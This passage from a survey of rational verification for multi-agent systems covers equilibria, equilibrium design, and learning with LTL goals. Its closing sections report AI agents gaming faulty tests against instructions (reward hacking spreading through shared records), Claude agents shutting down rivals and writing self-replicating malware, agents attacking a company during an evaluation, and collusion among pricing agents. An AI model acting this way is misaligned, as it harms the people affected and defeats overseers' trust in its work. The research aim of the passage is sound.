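In the three-agent game, agents 2 and 3 can guarantee themselves any payoffs with x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 1. An outcome is therefore stable against them only if x₂ ≥ 2 or x₃ ≥ 1. R meets neither condition, since it has x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. B and Y fail in the same way against the other two pairs. If the starting state gave everyone a payoff of 1 instead of −1, staying there would be stable, because one member of any pair that left would gain nothing.

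At the crossing, each agent alone can guarantee itself only 0, so stable payoffs must satisfy x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Together, the agents can achieve payoffs up to the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and both could gain from any point below it. The core therefore consists of the profiles whose payoffs are on that line. Strategies in this model have finite memory, so play eventually repeats, and from then on exactly one agent crosses in every round. This excludes the deadlock and recurring collisions, both of which the core with LTL goals allowed, but still allows one agent to take every turn.

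The geometry also helps with computation. Strategies in the core can be arbitrarily large, but if the core is non-empty, it contains a profile whose payoffs can be written down in polynomial space. An algorithm can therefore guess the payoffs instead of the strategies. Checking whether some coalition could improve on given payoffs is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class one level above NP. An algorithm for this check guesses a coalition and better payoffs for it, then solves a co-NP problem to confirm that the coalition can guarantee them.

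The logical approach that worked for LTL goals is harder to extend. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds reward thresholds to ATL\*. Its formulas can express that a coalition has a single strategy that enforces a temporal property and keeps certain average rewards above fixed numbers. With a threshold on a single kind of reward, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL\*.

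With LTL goals, "better off" means that a failed goal now holds, so the formula for the core can test each group of losers without referring to the chosen run. With average rewards, "better off" means better than the payoffs on the chosen run, and Najib's logic cannot refer to those payoffs. The logic can express that both agents at the crossing can get at least ½, which is enough to reject the deadlock, but it cannot directly express that no coalition can improve on the chosen run's payoffs. Najib notes that this rules out only the direct translation, and that some other formula might still express that the core is non-empty.

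### Chance

Real systems also have components that fail at random. In *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2021), Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues studied concurrent stochastic games, where the agents' joint action determines only the probabilities of the next states. An agent is satisfied if its LTL goal holds with probability 1. Checking properties of the Nash equilibria and checking properties of the core are both 2EXPTIME-complete, as they are in games without chance.

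This treatment is enough for some goals. If an agent at the crossing stalls in one out of ten attempts, turn-taking still lets both agents cross alone infinitely often with probability 1. But suppose agent 1 wants only to cross once before any collision, and agent 2's brakes fail in one round out of a hundred. Agent 1 can't be certain of success, so in the model it is indifferent between a plan that works 99% of the time and one that never works.

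Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) removed this limitation in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, where each agent maximises the probability that its goal holds. This change makes it undecidable whether some Nash equilibrium in non-random strategies satisfies a given LTL property with probability 1. Restricting the strategies can make the problem decidable again. If agents have no memory, for example, a finite game has only finitely many non-random strategy profiles to check.

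Both papers assume that the probabilities are known exactly, although engineers usually estimate them from data. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), He and Parker allow each probability to lie anywhere in an interval and check the system against the worst case. They extended the model checker PRISM-games to do this for contests between two opposing sides and for the Nash equilibria with the highest total payoff. For the crossing, an engineer could enter a brake failure rate between 0.5% and 2% instead of exactly 1%.

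### Hidden information

The punishments that sustain equilibria depend on the agents noticing a deviation. In *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2018), each agent sees only some of the system's variables. Whether a Nash equilibrium exists is then undecidable for three or more agents with LTL goals, but remains decidable in doubly exponential time for two.

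The number of agents matters because it determines who does the punishing. With two agents, the only punisher acts on what it sees, but with three, two punishers may have to coordinate against the third agent while seeing different things. The problem of designing separate controllers with different views was already known to be undecidable in general.

Limiting the strategies restores decidability for any number of agents:

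| Strategies allowed | Cost of checking whether an equilibrium exists |
|---|---|
| Memoryless: the action depends only on what the agent sees now | NEXPTIME (exponential time with guessing) |
| Myopic: the agent follows a fixed sequence whatever it sees | EXPSPACE (exponential space) |
| Polynomially bounded: the strategy's memory is at most polynomial in the size of the game | PSPACE |

These restrictions change which agreements the agents can keep. Taking turns by the clock is a myopic strategy, so two agents at the crossing can follow it without seeing each other. Threatening to block an agent that breaks the agreement is not myopic, because it requires reacting to what that agent does. The bound on memory is perhaps the easiest restriction for engineers to accept, since any real controller has limited memory, but a check under that bound doesn't cover agents with more memory.

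### When only part of a system is stable

A large system can lack an equilibrium because one small part of it has none. Suppose that agents 3 and 4 share a network with the two agents at the crossing and play the one-round matching game from earlier with each other, in which agent 3 wants to match. That game has no equilibrium, so the four-agent system has none either, even though nothing has changed at the crossing.

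Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) proposed a weaker requirement in *Local Equilibria in Logic-Based Multi-Player Games*. In a local equilibrium, no agent in a given coalition can gain by deviating alone, but agents outside it might. The aim is to find coalitions as large as possible. In the example, no profile is stable for all four agents, but turn-taking at the crossing together with matching choices by agents 3 and 4 is stable for everyone except agent 4.

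"Coalition" has a different meaning here than in the core. The members of a stable coalition need not have an agreement or act together, and the test covers only deviations by single agents.

How well a local equilibrium predicts behaviour depends on the agents left out. Agent 4 has a reason to change its choice. The change would not affect the crossing, so the prediction for agents 1 and 2 still holds, but the prediction for agent 3 does not, because agent 3 wants to match agent 4.

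## Changing incentives, learning agents and the bearing on AI safety

When a check finds a bad equilibrium, someone may be able to change the agents' rewards. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues called this equilibrium design in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2019). An outside party, the principal, adds rewards to an existing game with average rewards so that the new game's equilibria have a property φ.

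### Equilibrium design

The principal chooses a reward scheme κ. Each κᵢ(s) is a whole number, zero or more, that agent *i* receives on top of its usual reward whenever play visits state *s*. The scheme has to fit a budget β:

cost(κ) = Σᵢ Σₛ κᵢ(s) ≤ β

The sum counts each promise once, however often the agent collects on it, so β limits the size of the promises and not the total the principal eventually pays. There are two versions of the problem:

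- Weak implementation: can the principal afford a scheme that makes φ hold in at least one Nash equilibrium?
- Strong implementation: can it afford a scheme that leaves the game with at least one Nash equilibrium and makes φ hold in all of them?

Suppose that crossing alone pays the crosser 2 and everything else pays 0. Permanent collision is then an equilibrium, since an agent that waits instead still gets 0. Now the principal pays agent 1 a subsidy of 1 whenever agent 2 crosses alone:

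| What happens in a round | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 crosses alone | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 crosses alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both go, or both wait | 0 | 0 |

Against any fixed strategy of agent 2, agent 1 can wait whenever agent 2 goes and go whenever agent 2 waits. It then gets at least 1 in every round, so every equilibrium must give it an average of at least 1. Permanent collision gives agent 1 only 0, so it is no longer an equilibrium. Equilibria still exist, such as the one where agent 2 goes in every round and agent 1 waits. A budget of 1 is therefore enough for strong implementation of "someone crosses alone infinitely often", but 0 is not.

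Collisions can still occur in equilibrium with the subsidy. Suppose agent 1 goes in every round and agent 2 in every second round, so they collide half the time. Agent 1 averages 1 and can't do better by deviating if agent 2 would respond by going in every round. Agent 2 gets nothing, but it has no better option while agent 1 always goes. A subsidy of 2 removes this equilibrium. Agent 1 can then guarantee itself 2 in every round, which is the most it can get in any round, so in every equilibrium exactly one agent crosses in each round from some point on.

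Here the principal gets more for its money by favouring one agent than by splitting the 2 equally. With an equal split, each agent gets 1 when the other crosses. The agents could then cross once each, collide, and repeat the cycle. Each would average (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1, which is the most either can guarantee itself if the other punishes it.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that a principal who cares only about φ may well treat the agents unfairly. They therefore let the principal also demand a minimum for the agents' total payoff or for the payoff of the worst-off agent. Neither demand changes the complexity class:

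| Question | φ in LTL | φ in GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong implementation | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Weak implementation is no harder than checking an existing game of this kind, because the algorithm can guess the reward scheme along with the punishments and then run the usual path search. Strong implementation is harder for GR(1) because the algorithm must also rule out every bad equilibrium under the scheme it finds. Finding the smallest sufficient budget is harder still. For weak implementation with GR(1), it is as hard as computing the length of the shortest travelling salesman tour.

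Equilibrium design differs from mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises auctions and voting rules. A mechanism designer writes the rules of the game and judges the result by the players' payoffs. In equilibrium design, the principal can only add rewards to a game that already exists, and it wants a temporal property that the agents ignore. Road pricing is a good example, since a city can charge drivers far more easily than it can rebuild its streets. But the principal has to know the whole game, including every agent's rewards.

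### Taxes, memory and neural networks

Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge used taxes instead of subsidies in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023). Their agents care first about an LTL goal and only then about keeping costs down, so a tax cannot make an agent give up a goal it can achieve. It can still change what an agent does when its goal will fail anyway. At the crossing, a tax on collisions would end permanent collision, because an agent whose goal will fail anyway would rather wait and avoid the tax, but it would not end a deadlock in which both agents wait. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023), by the same authors, studies a principal who sees only some of the agents' choices and can reward only those.

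Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a reward scheme based only on the current state also cannot always enforce properties such as "the agents never collide". A finite initial period does not affect a long-run average, so the agents at the crossing can collide once and then settle into any equilibrium.

Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, addressed this weakness with reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read the states as play proceeds and set each agent's extra reward according to what has happened so far. Suppose that such a machine gives agent 1 an extra reward of 3 in every round until the first collision, and nothing afterwards. Agent 1 can secure an average of 3 by always waiting, but can average at most 2 after a collision, so no equilibrium contains a collision. The drawback is that the principal has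 to provide the extra reward forever.

Najib and Perelli account for this by deducting every payment from the principal's own average payoff. They ask whether some machine can raise that payoff by more than a given amount, either in the best equilibrium or in the worst. An algorithm that can get the answer to any NP problem in one step can solve both questions in polynomial time. The best machine may need infinite memory, so their method approximates its value as closely as the user wants.

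Other researchers have replaced exact search with machine learning. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train one neural network to modify games and use a second, pretrained network to predict the equilibrium of the modified game. The second network also shows how a small change in payoffs would shift the equilibrium, and they use this information to train the first. A single trained network handles games with two to sixteen actions per player.

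The method uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. Thoma and colleagues avoid Nash equilibria because they are hard to compute and a small change in payoffs can make some vanish and others appear. Correlated equilibria form a convex set, and the method always picks the most random one.

This makes learning possible, but it also means the network improves one equilibrium and may leave bad ones in place. The games also last only one round, so there is no temporal property to enforce. For a designer with thousands of small games to adjust, speed may matter more than these limits. Where one bad equilibrium could do serious damage, strong implementation is better if the game is small enough to analyse.

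### ALMANAC: learning to satisfy LTL goals

Equilibrium design needs a complete model of the game. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper that Gutierrez and Wooldridge co-wrote, dropped this requirement. Their algorithm, ALMANAC, lets a group of agents learn by trial and error in an environment with unknown transition probabilities. Given several LTL formulas φʲ with weights wⱼ, the agents try to maximise

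Σⱼ wⱼ · Pr(φʲ)

An LTL formula is true or false of an entire infinite run, so it gives a learner no feedback during the run. ALMANAC turns each formula into an automaton that visits accepting states infinitely often exactly when the run satisfies the formula. Each visit earns a reward of 1 and multiplies the value of later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1. Steps between visits don't reduce that value. A run with infinitely many visits is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and a run with only *f* visits is worth (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, infinitely many visits are worth 100 and ten visits about 9.6.

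The time between visits does not affect the score. At the crossing, an agent that crosses alone once every thousand rounds scores as well as one that does so every second round, which is what the goal GF(*p* ∧ ¬*q*) requires. Hammond and colleagues prove that, for a suitable γ, strategies that maximise this value also maximise the weighted probabilities. In earlier methods of this kind, states on a loop without rewards could keep inflating one another's estimated values, so ALMANAC waits for the next reward before updating them. A second estimate, with ordinary discounting, breaks ties in favour of faster strategies.

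The convergence guarantee depends on what each agent stores. If each agent stores only its own strategy, learning approaches a local optimum, where no agent can raise the shared score alone. At the crossing, one local optimum is that agent 2 always goes and agent 1 always waits, which satisfies only one of the two goals. If every agent stores the whole joint strategy and all use the same random seed, learning approaches a global optimum, but this takes more memory and computation. Both results hold only in the limit of endless training, and up to an error that depends on how well the strategies' mathematical form can fit the problem.

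They also rest on eight conditions. Most are technical, such as finitely many states and smoothly adjustable strategies, but one very restrictive condition requires that every combination of environment state and automaton state remain reachable from every other, whatever the agents do. Goals about what recurs can meet this condition, but a goal such as "the agents never collide" cannot if a collision is possible, because its automaton cannot return to its earlier states after the first collision. The guarantee therefore does not cover many of the properties that matter most for safety.

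Hammond and colleagues generated ten random games for each combination of size, number of agents (one to five) and number of formulas (one or two). They trained ALMANAC for 5,000 episodes and used the model checker PRISM to measure how far the learned strategies fell short of the best possible score. The average shortfall was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and reached 0.54 in one case. With a single formula of weight 1, a shortfall of 0.2 could mean success 70% of the time when 90% was possible. With two formulas and five agents, PRISM could not handle more than 32 states. ALMANAC can run on larger games, but PRISM cannot check how good its strategies are there.

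ALMANAC's agents all pursue the same weighted sum, so the results do not show how self-interested agents would learn. The later work on incentives also leaves this question open, and Gutierrez and colleagues list a link between equilibrium design and multi-agent reinforcement learning as a topic for future research.

### Harm from agents that do as they are told

Hammond is also the lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Gutierrez and Wooldridge are not among its authors, but it starts from a problem they share, which is that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. The report distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents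 that ought to compete.

Rational verification can represent all three as equilibria. Permanent collision at the crossing is a case of conflict. Collusion fits the method especially well, because a cartel relies on the same kind of threat that sustains many Nash equilibria. Pricing agents can keep prices high if each expects that undercutting the others will immediately start a price war. A regulator with a model of the market could use E-NASH to look for such an outcome and strong implementation to look for incentives that remove it.

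*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert one shared codebase into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Each agent had a legitimate task, and the harm came from combining the tasks. A small game with one codebase and an action for stopping a rival would have exposed the conflict in advance. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that are individually corrigible (they accept correction) can be incorrigible as a group.

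Gutierrez's papers on equilibrium design present it as a way to repair games with undesirable equilibria. Their main example is a pair of delivery robots that keep meeting in the same square. Equilibrium design might also make AI agents safer, but that depends on whether they behave like the agents in the model.

### Do AI agents behave like the agents in the model?

Some of the best evidence comes from Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid gave language-model agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. He told the agents not to write code to suit the test and to report any task they could not complete. Cheating rose from 7% among agents working alone to 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

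A game model would have been useful here before any agent ran. The system accepted whatever passed the visible tests. If the agents want acceptance, they all cheat in every equilibrium, because honest code cannot be accepted. A model with only a few states is enough to show this, since it describes the acceptance rule and not the inner workings of a language model. Modelling the system this way also helps identify a remedy, such as rewarding agents that report a faulty test. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

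However, the model fails to predict what the agents did. Agents that wanted acceptance should have cheated even when working alone, and agents that wanted to obey the rule should never have cheated, whatever their teammates did. Cheats spread even when they were rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Information about what the system would accept doesn't explain this, because an agent seeking acceptance should have learned from the record not to cheat. Vaid suggests that the record may also have given the agents a method, since it contained working code that passed the faulty test.

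The closest thing to a change of incentives was adding a line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In a game with identical rational agents, a penalty either stops cheating by making it unprofitable or has no effect. The agents here only read about another agent's penalty, and their own rewards did not change, so this is not a direct test of equilibrium design. Still, a designer could not have calculated the drop to 68% from the size of the penalty.

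LTL can express more complicated goals, and the formal model would fit most of the agents in the main experiments if their goal were "follow the rule until a teammate's cheat appears". But the designer would have to discover such goals by experiment, separately for each AI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A check based on one AI model's goals could therefore fail after a switch to another.

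Designers could also use measured frequencies of behaviour instead of assuming that agents are rational. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A probabilistic model checker could use such figures to estimate how far cheating would spread. It could not predict the effects of untried incentives, and predicting those effects is the main reason for modelling goals.

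More capable agents may pursue their goals more consistently and so fit the model better, but the evidence so far is mixed. The agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment pursued their goals all too consistently. But in another incident that Anderson describes, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and one of them justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing it.

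Size is a separate obstacle. EVE struggles with a few hundred states, and a language model that exchanges free text has no usable state graph. Engineers can still verify the rules around the agents, such as who may approve a change, and monitor the rest while the system runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that monitors negotiating agents in this way. For speed, it checks individual messages against fixed rules instead of proving properties of the whole system. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had applied formal verification to whether language-model agents keep to a negotiation protocol.

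Even when the goals are known and the model is small, a game may have both good and bad equilibria. Strong implementation removes the bad ones. If the principal can afford only weak implementation, it has to steer the agents towards a good equilibrium, for example by announcing it. Vaid's results suggest that the timing of such messages matters. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if a cheat in the record carried no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.
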